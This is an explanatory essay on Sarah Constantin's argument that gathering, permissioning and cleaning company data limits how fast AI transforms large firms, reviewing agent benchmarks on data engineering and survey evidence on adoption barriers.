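# Sarah Constantin's "The Great Data Integration Schlep": company data as a limit on the speed of AI adoption

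## The 2024 post and its central claim

"The Great Data Integration Schlep" is a September 2024 essay by Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who has worked on machine learning in industry. Constantin argues that AI will change large companies only as fast as people can prepare the companies' data. These companies keep their records in many places and forms. Before an AI system can learn much from the records, people have to gather them, get permission to share them and make them consistent.

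Data integration is the work of bringing an organisation's scattered records into one place and one consistent form, so that people can analyse them together. A retailer that keeps web orders in one database and shop sales in another, with different customer numbers in each, has to integrate the two before it can count the people who buy in both. A data silo is a store of data that only one machine, team or department can reach. The problem is much older than current AI. In the 1990s many companies tried to assemble their customer records into a single "data warehouse" for their business analysts. According to an article in CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the average project cost twice as much and took twice as long as planned, because the companies underestimated how hard it would be to put the data in order.

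Constantin published the essay in *Rough Diamonds*, her Substack newsletter, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large readership in AI, where it is dated 13 September 2024. "Schlep" came into American English from Yiddish and means a tedious, unpleasant task. The word is common among founders of technology companies because of the investor Paul Graham's essay *Schlep Blindness* (2012), which describes programmers who want to write clever software and collect the money without negotiating with other companies or handling other people's broken code. Graham thought this dislike was so strong and unconscious that it made programmers overlook good business ideas. In his example, every programmer who took payments online knew for over a decade how painful it was, but hardly anyone tried to fix it before the payments company Stripe did. Constantin does not cite Graham, but she similarly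 says that she learned about data integration on the job and had never seen anyone write it up explicitly. If Graham is right, people who forecast the effects of software may overlook this work for the same reason.

Constantin came to the subject through her jobs. She received a mathematics degree from Princeton in 2010 and a doctorate from Yale in 2015, according to an older home page of hers. In 2016 and 2017 she worked at Palantir, a software company that then marketed itself as a data integration business. The biographical note to her *LLM Applications I Want to See* (2025), an article on uses for large language models, lists her role there as deployed computational engineer, and she writes that she was embedded with a customer. Her profile, *Sarah Constantin*, also lists machine learning for drug discovery, video analysis for self-driving trucks, and a period at Nanotronics, a company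 that she says built AI-controlled factories for every manufacturing industry. So she had seen the problem both as an outsider asking a client for its records and as someone trying to run factory equipment with AI.

### Factory data and the four steps of integration

The essay opens with buzzwords of industrial computing, such as "digital transformation" and "the Fourth Industrial Revolution". Constantin says they do mean something, which is putting all of a company's data on computers so that people can analyse it. This is more modest than the phrases suggest, and it has to come before any AI. Until the records are in one place, in rows and columns, nobody can compute even an average across them.

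Constantin reports that a lot of important manufacturing data, including lab notebooks, quality reports and work orders, is still on paper. Other records are "barely digitized", meaning that someone has scanned the paper and saved the image. These scans preserve the records but are useless for searching or statistics. She had heard of a major aerospace manufacturer that kept all its aircraft quality tests as scans of forms filled in by hand. To find out whether a defect was becoming more common, an employee would have had to read the forms one by one.

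Newer factory machines generate plenty of data, including sensor readings, the movements of their parts and every change to their settings, but they often store it only internally. Constantin writes that in a semiconductor plant, the team that runs one machine may be unable to see the data from the machine beside it.

Factories use some of the data they record. For nearly a century process engineers have practised statistical process control, in which they track a few measurements and adjust production when those drift. The rest is "data exhaust", which the company ignores and may delete. Constantin says this data may bear on how well the plant performs, but nobody knows how, and the people on site lack the means to find out. Managers therefore have good reason to hesitate before paying for integration, since they cannot tell in advance what the neglected records will yield. This uncertainty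 is one reason manufacturers are often sceptical of proposals to "use AI". Another is that such proposals assume one large dataset covering the whole production line, which they do not have. Even a company with such a dataset may lack tools for using it. At an unusually modern manufacturing start-up, she writes, the usual method might be to export a file and run basic statistics in Excel.

Getting from this condition to a usable dataset takes four steps:

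1. Obtain the data from whoever holds it.
2. Digitise whatever is still on paper or in scanned images.
3. Clean it, which means correcting, standardising and interpreting the records so that a program can use them.
4. Build the computer systems that store the data, answer queries and supply it to other programs.

Suppose engineers at a chip plant want to know whether small temperature changes in one machine predict faults that inspectors find weeks later. The temperatures are in the machine's log, which the team that runs it has to agree to hand over. The inspection results are on scanned forms, so someone has to turn the handwriting into a table. The log identifies chips by when they passed through the machine, but the forms identify them by batch, so the engineers need a third record, perhaps a paper work order, to match the two. If the machine's clock was off by an hour for part of the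 year, someone has to notice. The engineers can load everything into a database and run the comparison only after this work is done. The comparison itself takes a few minutes.

Constantin thinks most of the difficulty lies in obtaining the data, which requires persuading people and dealing with security rules, and in cleaning it, which requires judgement. She sees building the systems as much less of an obstacle. She writes that Palantir's databases and analysis tools worked fine but, as far as she knew, were nothing exceptional in the technology industry.

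This trouble also occurs outside old factories. The mathematician Jeremy Kun described it at Google in *Math Versus Data* (2019). His organisation ran the optimisation models that plan the growth and upkeep of the company's data centres. Many of these are integer linear programs, which choose whole-number quantities to get the best result within a set of constraints. Kun wrote that the real hard part was getting the data. Colleagues promised data that never arrived, and his team designed its system around features that went stale before anyone could use them. Google has about as little paper as any large company, so digitising records does not by itself solve the problem.

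### The argument in premises

Constantin does not number the steps of her argument, but it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once people have taken the easy gains from public internet data, AI can have a serious economic impact only by learning from business data and raising the productivity of large companies.
2. That requires data integration, which has to begin almost afresh at each company.
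3. Integration moves at the speed of human persuasion and learning.
4. **So:** AI will not transform the economy instantaneously once the models are good enough.

Her main illustration is research and development, where many people imagine an AI researcher inventing new technologies in large numbers. Constantin points out that most corporate research happens inside big manufacturers that spend heavily on science and engineering, such as makers of semiconductors, drugs, cars and aircraft, and that these firms keep their results private. A vendor would need enough access to those results to train the AI. It would then have to run small trials inside the company until managers trusted the system enough to let it work freely. It would have to start again almost from scratch with the next client. Constantin wrote in September 2024 that hardly anyone was doing this yet.

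Readers most directly attacked the premise about large companies. A LessWrong commenter who had done similar data work and agreed with Constantin's description of it replied that a sufficiently capable AI would not need to go through existing firms, because it could learn from published papers and public datasets and use robots to run its own experiments. Constantin conceded the point, which she called "potentially the whole game". She expected such systems within a few years, but only in fields where a machine can easily carry out the experiments. Her argument therefore covers AI that works through existing companies and puts no limit on AI that can gather its own evidence.

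Something also depends on what "learning from business data" means. Constantin writes as a machine-learning engineer, for whom using AI means building a model around a big dataset, and on that understanding integration plainly has to come first. Another commenter suggested that a company could simply give an AI system the access it gives an employee. New employees are useful long before anyone has merged the company's databases, since they read what they need and ask about the rest. A reply on the same page noted that banks and other regulated firms grant access project by project, with a chain of signatures so that they can hold someone accountable, and that somebody would have to be willing to sign for the AI. I take this exchange to weaken the need for a single clean dataset

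, but to leave the need for permission where it was.

Other practitioners support the claim that the work begins almost afresh each time. The University at Buffalo's *Re-using work in data integration* (2020) observes that exceptions are the norm. Someone has to encode that "NY" and "New York" are the same place, convert units, and turn street addresses into map positions. Even when the old code is available, adding a third dataset to two that already fit together is nearly as much work as joining the first two. This evidence concerns successive datasets, not successive companies, but a new client brings new datasets. In *Hard data integration problems at Carbonfact*, Max Halford describes a firm that uses purchase orders, bills of materials and energy records to measure the carbon footprint of clothing. He writes that every customer has a unique IT setup, but that the business depends on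 not redoing the same work for each of them. Vendors have a strong motive to make the work reusable, and better tools could change the situation that Constantin described in 2024 as starting "virtually from scratch".

Even if each company needs its own data integration work, many companies can do it at the same time. Repeating the work raises the total cost, but it slows AI adoption across the economy only if the people who can do it are scarce or if each company is slow to adopt AI. Constantin believes both are true. The work takes well-paid people with good judgement, and the hours grow roughly in line with the amount of data. Executives also have to decide that the tool is worth its setup costs, and staff have to change how they work. This is what she means by saying that AI "moves at the speed of human adaptation", and she compares it with how businesses adopted computers.

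Constantin's conclusion is modest. She denies that AI is overrated, and she thinks that people can do all of this work and that the returns can be extremely high. She doesn't say when companies will have finished or estimate economic growth with or without the delay, so anyone who wants to base a forecast on the essay needs another source for the length of the delay. One LessWrong commenter, who worked in the software industry, thought she had underrated how much big companies already valued their data and how much AI would speed up the cleaning, and expected the main channels for sharing business data to be in place within "a few years at most". The commenter disagrees with her about pace, but Constantin could accept that figure without giving up her conclusion, because a few years is still a delay.

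Constantin's evidence is what she saw and heard at work. The moderator who marked the essay as a recommended post on LessWrong likewise described it as closer to a report of first-hand experience than to research, and praised its detail. Such testimony is good evidence that these obstacles exist and of how they operate, but poor evidence of how common they are. She names none of the manufacturers, and she heard the story of the aerospace company second-hand. She may also have seen unusually bad cases at Palantir, since by her account its commercial side sold only to firms in danger of going out of business.

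### Reception

Readers on LessWrong left 20 comments on the essay and gave it 279 points, which put it among the site's fifty highest-scoring posts of 2024. Several commenters who worked with data in clinical trials, school education and finance recognised what it described. One had spent eighteen months at a hedge fund that bought financial data from specialist suppliers. Although the suppliers had put great effort into standardising the data, the fund's staff still spent a lot of time cleaning it. The essayist Gwern lists the piece in the *'tech economics' directory* of his website.

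Some readers took the essay's argument further than Constantin had. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum cited it as a reason to doubt a fast AI "takeoff", in which AI would pass some point and then improve so quickly that it would affect the world almost at once. The post's writer added electricity to Constantin's example of computers and mentioned decades of delay. Constantin's essay doesn't use the word "takeoff" or refer to decades to come.

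## Why obtaining and cleaning company data takes so much labour

Constantin thinks that obtaining and cleaning the data take most of the labour in the four steps of integration. She calls obtaining it "a hard human problem". She writes that it isn't unusual for a software vendor to find it easier to close a multi-million-dollar sale to a large company than to get the data its software needs. In such cases, the customer's own staff are delaying work that the company has already paid for.

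### Getting permission

Constantin calls the work of getting permission "data access negotiation". Part of it concerns security rules, some of which exist for good reason. Chipmakers worry about industrial espionage and do not want competitors to get pictures of half-finished chips or details of how they are made. They keep factory data off the cloud, and some of their plants are "air-gapped", meaning nothing inside is connected to the open internet. A vendor needs approval either to move the data to its own computers or to install its computers inside. One company Constantin worked with required vendors to spend over $1 million of their own money on an ultra-secure room for its data before they had closed the sale.

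This problem is worse in large companies, where several departments may have their own IT policies, some of which contradict each other or rule out large-scale integration. Drug companies often keep trade secrets from their own departments, so a dataset that spans two departments can break the rules even if no outsider sees it.

Other obstacles are personal. Some employees fear that a new tool will take over their jobs or make their performance look bad. Some departments are rivals and would rather not share data. Many people are busy, and helping a vendor takes time away from their own work, so a request for data can fail just because nobody gets round to it.

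### How Palantir got its customers' data

Palantir dealt with this by hiring people. When Constantin worked there, at least a third of the staff went to customers' sites to set up the software, adapt it, teach employees to use it and negotiate for data. (AI companies now hire for the same kind of job, under the title of forward-deployed engineer.) As she describes it, the method for commercial customers ran as follows:

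1. Sell only to companies in so much trouble that they might go out of business.
2. Win over the top executives, who care about the survival of the whole company and whose reputations gain from leading a big initiative.
3. Win over the front-line workers by spending time with them on site and making their jobs easier.
4. Use both groups against the managers in between, often in IT or data science, who would rather keep an outside vendor off their territory. The executives order them to hand over data quickly, and the workers press them for the new tools.

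The first step makes sense because a company that fears for its survival has a reason to override its own policies and managers. Choosing such customers also limits how far the method can spread, since most companies are not in that position at any given time. Constantin calls the whole approach "virtually impossible to systematize", and thinks this is why there aren't a hundred Palantirs.

Palantir's staff also had to work out what was going wrong inside the customer's company, where everyone gave a different account of the problem. At the company where Constantin worked on site, a data science department of about ten people was responsible for producing a single risk score for another department to act on. The head of that other department did not believe in probabilities between zero and one, so he threw the score away, and the data scientists' work had no effect on the company. Someone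 had to talk to him to discover this, because the score and its delivery may have been fine and the databases would not have revealed the problem.

Palantir's own account puts more weight on software. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar*, Sankar says that the company's first product assumed customers had already integrated their data. They all claimed they had, but he found "a complete mess". Palantir therefore set out to "productize data integration", so that it would stop being a "five-year never ending consulting project". It built Foundry, a platform it sold first to commercial customers. Sankar calls 2017 the critical year because Palantir then moved its commercial customers from earlier, more varied systems onto Foundry. Financially, it was arguably the worst year in the company's history.

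Constantin was at Palantir in 2016 and 2017, while this change was taking place, so software may since have taken over some of the labour she describes. But Sankar had a product to promote, and the tools he lists are for connecting data sources, keeping the connections working over the years and attaching models to the data. None of them helps when a manager is reluctant to share a table. The two accounts are compatible if Foundry made the technical work repeatable but people still had to do the persuading. Ted Mabrey, Palantir's head of global commercial business, describes a problem similar to the one with the risk score. He tells Stratechery that after integrating the data the company found "an ocean of a gap" between an insight and the front-line staff who were supposed to use it.

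### The two sensor columns

Constantin says that programs can do parts of data cleaning, much of which consists of removing commas, putting dates into one format and filling in missing values consistently. But they cannot, for example, decide whether to delete one of two identical columns of sensor readings. If both columns record one sensor's output, an engineer can safely delete one. But they may come from two sensors that agreed in this run only because someone had switched off the setting that lets them differ. Deleting a column would then discard a measurement that will matter once the setting is on again.

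Both situations produce the same table, so nobody can tell them apart from the table alone. A person who runs the machine may know the answer, or the manual may show how many sensors it has. Failing that, an engineer could turn the setting on, run the machine again and see whether the columns separate.

Constantin concludes that software alone can never remove this kind of ambiguity, which is true of software that receives only the table. An AI system that could read the manual, write to the operator or run the test could resolve it as an employee would. It would need permission to do those things, so part of the cleaning problem becomes an access problem.

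In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an error "locally reversible" if a rule can undo it, as when a city and its state are run together in one field. A "constrained" error leaves a few candidates for the right value, and an "underdetermined" one can't be repaired without more information. The category depends on the information the cleaner is given, so the question about the sensors is underdetermined for someone who has only the table but may have an easy answer for someone who also has the manual.

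Sometimes the information no longer exists, or never did. Halford describes product databases that keep no old versions. When a clothing brand switches a shirt from cotton to organic cotton, the change applies to every past order, and the database no longer shows what those shirts contained. Another customer told his firm that 70% of its fabrics were recycled, but the dashboard showed 0% because the menu in which staff entered materials had no option for "recycled". The sustainability team had existed for three years without noticing. It took both firms some digging to discover that nobody had ever recorded which fabrics were recycled, so no cleaning method could have recovered that information.

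### What AI agents can do with company data

In 2024 Constantin expected language models to take over a substantial part of data cleaning, but her own trials with ChatGPT and Claude disappointed her. Repeatedly asking a chatbot to fix a file took longer than writing a script. She acknowledged that better prompts, specialised training or more software around the model might help. *Mind the Data Gap* (2024) reports that language models were considerably worse at identifying what the columns of an enterprise dataset contained than those of a public one. In *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering*, Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues name three features of company data that existing methods often overlook: very large tables, more complex tasks and the need for internal knowledge.

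Since then researchers have moved from chatbots to agents, which can run code, read the error messages and try again. In each of ELT-Bench's 100 tasks, an agent copies data from databases, files and web services into a warehouse, then reshapes it into specified tables. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, reran the benchmark with the same agent software and a newer model. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the agent had loaded the data correctly in 37% of tasks and built 1% of the tables. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, those figures rose to 96% and 22.66%. *ELT-Bench-Verified* also attributes a third of the columns that didn't match the answer key to flaws in the benchmark. In one case the agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441 and the answer key had 4.41. After corrections, the share of tables built rose to 32.51%. Most of the agent's real errors were faulty query logic and incorrect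 table joins, which can drop valid rows or create false ones.

For 30 columns, no reasonable reading of the instructions gave the values in the answer key. Three data engineers with full access to the source data then wrote their own queries for these columns, and pairs of them agreed on average only 57.8% of the time. One column was supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", which could mean the user with the most posts, the most upvotes or the highest reputation. Even a better model can't reliably fill in such a column until people decide what it means.

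Newer models do well on tasks closer to a company's daily work, though not reliably. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 100 tasks built from production code by professional data engineers. The best, GPT 5.5, scored 74.9 out of 100 on a scale that combines correct output with sound working habits. The model Hy3 solved about 76% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 49% in all three. AI models also grade this work leniently. Two models gave the output of Claude Opus 4.8 scores of 82.1 and 84.4, while checks that ran the code gave it 74.3.

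Answering questions from several databases at once is harder still. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six enterprises that were building AI agents to do this. The enterprises' data was proprietary, so the researchers took public datasets and introduced the same kinds of disorder. For example, the same book might be "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another. The best agent answered 57% of the 104 questions correctly on a single attempt. When agents went wrong, they had usually found the right data but planned the calculation badly or made a mistake in carrying it out. One program that searched for "MALE" also counted every "FEMALE". Many questions also required knowledge "not inferable from the data alone", for instance that an analyst should compute a share's volatility from prices adjusted for splits and dividends.

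Ma and colleagues gave the agents the right databases, whereas *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) made agents choose from catalogues of 11 to 166 databases. Even the best configuration completed only 16.99% of the work from start to finish. When requests were ambiguous, letting the agent ask a simulated user one clarifying question raised its success at finding the right source by about 40 percentage points. *kRAIG* (2026) likewise attributes its agent's higher success to asking for missing setup details before building anything, where other agents guess. These gains suggest that some failures occur because the agent lacks information that an available colleague could supply in a sentence.

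*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) bears on whether a company could leave an agent unsupervised. Kothari had eleven models write data pipelines, the programs that keep a table up to date as records come in. Between 86% and 100% of each model's pipelines passed the usual single test. Kothari then ran them again with records that arrived late, twice or out of order, as they do in practice. Among the pipelines that had passed, 7.0% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol and 79.2% of those by Codestral now gave wrong results without any error message. Models often counted repeated records twice. Four human engineers who tried five of the tasks also made mistakes, mostly with the order of records, so it would be unfair to compare the models with a flawless engineer. But someone still has to check the results, because a wrong revenue figure may go unnoticed for a quarter.

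Yang and colleagues also replaced the real film titles and people in a table with invented ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy in repairing release years fell from 91% to 18%, although the candidate years were still there. A company's part numbers and project codes are as unfamiliar to a model as those invented films, so scores on public data can overstate how well it will clean company data. Methods that rely on patterns within the table may lose less accuracy. *TabClean* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write a cleaning program from a small set of examples that people have corrected, and the program then runs without a language model. Yang and colleagues found that the system still scored high on two other tables after they changed the names. People still have to correct examples for each new table, but cleaning later records in the same table takes little further work.

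The most direct evidence on labour comes from the engineering company Bosch. The survey *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026) describes two kinds of matching in data integration: schema matching (finding columns that mean the same thing) and entity matching (finding records of the same thing). *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (Monka, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both. On a public test of schema matching, the system ranked a correct candidate first for every column. Entity matching in Bosch's own vehicle catalogues was much harder. Matching a record that lists a 1000 cc engine to a catalogue entry that lists 1.0 litres requires converting the units, and the language model left out that conversion for one make of car. For that make, the model alone scored 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed matches. Selecting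 the relevant fields and standardising units and formats raised the score to only 0.32, while strict rules that removed impossible candidates before the model chose raised it to 0.60. Relaxing the rules where they failed and adding an expert's hint about which attributes mattered most raised it to 0.63. The full system averaged 0.70 across seven makes.

Even with these errors, the system cut the median time an expert spent on each make from 10.5 days to 1.5, a saving of about 86% on a task that Constantin would recognise as data cleaning. The system still needs an expert to supply missing conversions. The study of expert time was small, and the 10.5-day figure is for work in spreadsheets, which older rule-based software had already improved on.

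The low scores will probably not last. Switching to a different model raised the loading score on ELT-Bench from 37% to 96%, and newer models have already replaced several of the ones tested. Higher scores would not mean that permission to use the data is easier to get, though. ELT-Bench provides the connection details for every source, and Ma and colleagues note that their test leaves out companies' access-control policies. The 96% therefore measures how well an agent can fetch data after someone has agreed to give it access.

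### Giving an agent an employee's access

The LessWrong commenter who proposed giving an AI system the same access as an employee was in effect denying that permission is a special problem for AI. The reply about banks, where someone has to sign for each grant of access, added that companies have a sense of how much damage one person can do and would be wise to think differently about automated systems. Kothari's results point to a specific risk for the person signing, which is that pipelines can go wrong without anyone being alerted.

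An ordinary employee's access would also be too narrow for an agent. In a chip plant where each team can see only its own machine's data, an agent with one engineer's permissions would see data from only one machine. To integrate the plant's data, it would need the combined permissions of many employees, which perhaps nobody in the company has, and the people in charge of each source would have to agree. Running the agent on the company's own computers would avoid the objection to sending data outside. Another commenter mentioned Syft, a tool for computing on private data inside protected systems, as a way to lower the barriers between organisations or within a bureaucratic one. Either approach could satisfy a security office, but a manager who fears job losses in the department would still have a reason to stall.

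### How much labour automation could save

One of Constantin's critics on LessWrong expected existing AI to speed up data integration "by orders of magnitude", and gave automated cleaning as the example. To see what that would take, suppose a company has 40 data sources, and each needs 60 hours of negotiation and 80 hours of cleaning.

| Invented case | Negotiation (hours) | Cleaning (hours) | Total (hours) |
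|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No automation | 2,400 | 3,200 | 5,600 |
| AI does 90% of the cleaning | 2,400 | 320 | 2,720 |
| Cleaning takes no labour | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

Automating 90% of the cleaning saves about half the total labour. Automating all of it saves little more, reducing the total by a factor of only 2.3. A tenfold reduction would leave 14 hours per source. With 90% of the cleaning automated, the rest would take 8 of those hours, so the company would have to cut negotiation from 60 hours to 6.

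The result depends heavily on how the hours are split between negotiation and cleaning, and neither Constantin nor the commenter gives figures for the split. With 20 hours of negotiation and 120 of cleaning per source, the total would still be 5,600 hours, but it would fall to 800, a seventh as much, if cleaning took no time. The commenter's forecast is more plausible for a company with messy records but co-operative departments than for an air-gapped chip plant.

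The labour a project needs is proportional to the number of sources and determines its cost, but not how long it takes. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need about three years for the 5,600 hours, while twenty people working in parallel could finish in seven weeks. Yet Constantin says that setting up a large business system such as Salesforce can easily take a year or more, even though some firms specialise entirely in this work.

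Adding people doesn't help if suitable negotiators are scarce, as Constantin believes they are. It also doesn't help when the steps have to happen in order. Engineers cannot clean a table before they have it, and a security office may take weeks to review a form that took an hour to fill in. If five departments each need six weeks to approve a request, and each waits for the one before, the project will take at least 30 weeks, even if AI does all the cleaning overnight.

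## What evidence since 2024 says about the causes of slow adoption

A slow security office can delay one company's project, but researchers have to compare many companies to find out whether data work is the main reason AI spreads slowly. If it is, companies with scattered records should adopt AI later than companies of the same size and industry with organized records. The evidence would count against this explanation if companies that don't use AI mostly cited cost, a lack of skills or having no use for it, or if AI use climbed quickly as models improved, even in companies that hadn't integrated their data.

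### How many companies use AI, and what they use it for

Simple uses of AI have spread fast. Among EU companies with at least ten employees, 8% used AI in 2023 and 20% did in 2025 (Statistik Austria, 2026). Part of that rise comes from a wider definition of AI, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. In Germany the share was 26% in 2025. Destatis, the German statistics office, puts it at 37% for 2026, and at 73% for companies with 250 or more employees (*Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*, 2026).

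Among German companies that use AI, 59% use it to create images, video or audio, and 54% use it to analyse text. Only 20% use machine learning, the category closest to what Constantin meant by learning from business data. An employee can make a picture for a brochure without merging databases, so many companies can start using AI before they integrate any data. But Constantin's premise was about serious economic impact, and making brochure pictures does not have that kind of impact.

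The American figures also depend on how deep the use is. In October 2025, 10% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. The Bureau then widened its question to cover any business function, and 18% said yes between November and January, according to its working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Those businesses employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more. The share stayed between 17% and 20% until May, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. Much of this use is light. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that most businesses with AI in the state had made no changes to their operations to support it.

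Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure deeper use. They took the annual reports that 510 of America's largest listed companies filed between 2016 and 2025, extracted the paragraphs that mention AI, and had a language model score each company from 1 to 5 for each year. A company gets a 1 if it mentions AI only as a future risk. It gets a 3, which the researchers call the pilot phase, if it has put AI into some products or processes but does not yet stress the financial effect. (A pilot is a small trial inside a company before wider use.) A 4 requires AI at production scale with explicit expectations of savings or revenue, and a 5 requires AI throughout the business. US law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, so they should contain less hype than press releases.

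The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, when it was 62% in the technology sector. In most other industries, most companies were still in the pilot phase, including 85% of banks and 64% of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Only 6% of capital-goods makers, such as aircraft and machinery manufacturers, scored 4 or 5, and no materials company did.

Constantin's argument predicts this pattern, since she had drug companies and manufacturers in mind. Yu and colleagues suggest that large technology firms can adopt AI at scale partly because their data systems are more complete, but they also mention computing capacity, experience and competitive pressure, and they did not measure the state of any company's data. Half of the semiconductor companies scored 4 or 5, although chipmakers guard their factory data more closely than almost anyone. This is weaker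 evidence against Constantin's argument than it seems, because the scores mix the AI a company uses with the AI it sells, and many chip companies sell hardware for AI. The scores also depend on what a company chooses to write. Apple gets a 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, although its phones have relied on machine learning for most of that time.

### The reasons companies give

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks companies without AI whether they ever considered it. Those that did can give several reasons for going no further. Statistik Austria published the results for 2025:

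| Answer | EU, % of companies without AI | Austria, % of companies without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never considered AI | 86 | 77 |
| Lack of expertise | 10 | 15 |
| Unclear legal position | 8 | 11 |
| Privacy concerns | 7 | 11 |
| Data missing or of poor quality | 6 | 9 |
| Incompatible equipment, software or systems | 6 | 8 |
| Cost | 5 | 6 |
| Ethical concerns | 3 | 6 |
| AI not useful to the company | 3 | 5 |

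Most companies without AI have never considered it, so scattered records cannot be what put them off. Other surveys had similar results. In North Carolina, businesses with no plans for AI most often said that it did not apply to them, and the second most common reason was that they did not know what it could do. A German research institute, IAW (2026), also found that such firms mainly saw no use for it. But these surveys include many small firms, and Constantin was writing about large ones.

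The companies that did consider AI are more informative. The AI Council at BCCI reports that 70% of them lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the law and 53% worried about privacy, while only 18% thought AI would not be useful. About four in ten cited data problems, calculated by dividing the EU figures in the table. Data problems are therefore common in this group, but they are not the most common complaint. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) breaks the figures down by company size, and data problems rank fourth for both medium-sized and large companies.

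This ranking counts against data integration being the main constraint, but less than it seems to, because the answers overlap. A company with nobody who can join its databases may answer "lack of expertise". Privacy and legal worries can be reasons for refusing access to data, and Constantin counts getting that access as part of data integration. Eurostat also asks the question only of companies that do not use AI. In 2025, 55% of EU companies with 250 or more employees already used it, so its answers leave out most of the large companies that could have discovered a data problem by trying to build something.

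Some EU countries where companies report data problems more often also have above-average AI adoption. In Finland, 10.3% of medium-sized companies cite missing data, the highest share in the EU, where the average is 6.5%. Yet 38% of all Finnish companies use AI, a share exceeded only in Denmark. Austrian companies name every obstacle in the table more often than the EU average, and their adoption is also above average. This is probably because companies only find out that their data is in poor shape once they seriously consider using AI. If so, a rise in complaints about data could be a sign that adoption is speeding up.

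For *Künstliche Intelligenz, Souveränität und Resilienz* (2026), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) asked companies about obstacles to using data. About 60% named legal uncertainty, about half named technical obstacles and about 30% named poor data quality. This fits Constantin's view that getting permission to use data is harder than cleaning it. But the companies seem to be worried about the law, whereas she mostly described rival departments and reluctant managers.

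Companies that sell industrial software and services publish their own surveys, which are weaker evidence because the sponsor picks the respondents and often sells a solution to the problems they report. Parsec, which makes software for running factories, asked 1,200 people about barriers to wider use of AI. High implementation costs came first at 40%, followed by privacy and security at 39% and difficulty integrating with existing systems at 38%. Even in a random sample of that size, differences of one or two points could be chance, so the survey does not establish that cost matters most. Cost is also hard to separate from data integration as an explanation, because integration is one of the things a company has to pay for.

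*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) is closer to Constantin's account. It lists six obstacles to using AI in a large company: data, access rights, security, governance, cost and getting people to change how they work. The first three are part of what Constantin describes. According to Costa, assembling clean data sources that the system has permission to use routinely takes the largest share of the effort. But Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and the paper's chart of where the effort goes is an illustration that isn't based on measurements.

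AI companies' hiring of forward-deployed engineers, who work at customers' sites, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It suggests that vendors don't expect large customers to manage alone. But data is only part of these engineers' job, and a payroll figure would not show how much of their time it takes. A vendor may also send them to win a customer from a competitor.

### American factories and the J-curve

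The closest thing to a test of whether scattered data slows adoption is a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American factories, covering 2021. McElheran, Yang and colleagues, who helped design its questions, estimate in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) that 91% of plants stored at least some information digitally, but only 23% used any AI. That gap is consistent with Constantin's view that digitising records is the easier part.

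After allowing for size, industry and several other differences, the researchers found that plants that spent more on cloud computing used more AI. So did plants that already used predictive analytics (statistical forecasts from past data). Spending on a plant's own computers showed no such link. A plant that forecasts from its records has presumably put some of them in order, so the result for predictive analytics favours Constantin's explanation. But it is a correlation, and a plant with more to gain from prediction would probably adopt both predictive analytics and AI. In a shorter paper on the same survey, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that organisational readiness is a key barrier. Readiness could include the state of a plant's data, among many other things.

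When the Census Bureau asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed AI adoption, 43% named cost, 28% could not identify a use for it and 12% named a lack of expertise. The published list of barriers has no entry for data. A manager who thought it would take too long to match machine logs with inspection forms would probably have chosen cost, so the survey doesn't show how many of the 43% had the cost of data integration in mind.

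Engineers who work on industrial AI rank data higher among the obstacles. In *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) call data quality one of the most critical challenges. They also say that a model trained on one machine, production line or factory often performs poorly on another. This is a second reason to accept Constantin's claim about starting afresh, because even a plant with clean data may be unable to reuse another plant's model.

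McElheran and colleagues also found a problem that has little to do with data. When a company adopts a major new technology, its results often dip before they improve, a pattern economists call a "J-curve" because of its shape on a graph. The usual explanation is that the company first has to retrain people and redesign its processes. Part of the dip is an accounting effect, because the company's books don't record this work as an investment. But the researchers also found real disruption in the factories.

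Plants one standard deviation higher on an index combining the measures of AI use produced about 1.3% less from the same labour, materials and capital. The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing plants that did and did not report a lack of AI expertise. They estimated a far larger loss, about 44%, but only for the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. Among these plants, those that took up AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people.

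The losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old. About half of their losses came from abandoning management practices that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff. The researchers' example is a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards for managers to collect and act on. If a new AI system displaces a routine like that, the plant loses knowledge that was never in a database.

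Later results were better. Between 2017 and 2021, firms one standard deviation higher on the index increased employment by 0.8% more than others, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. This comparison covers only firms that survived the dip, and the researchers warn that it probably overstates AI's benefits.

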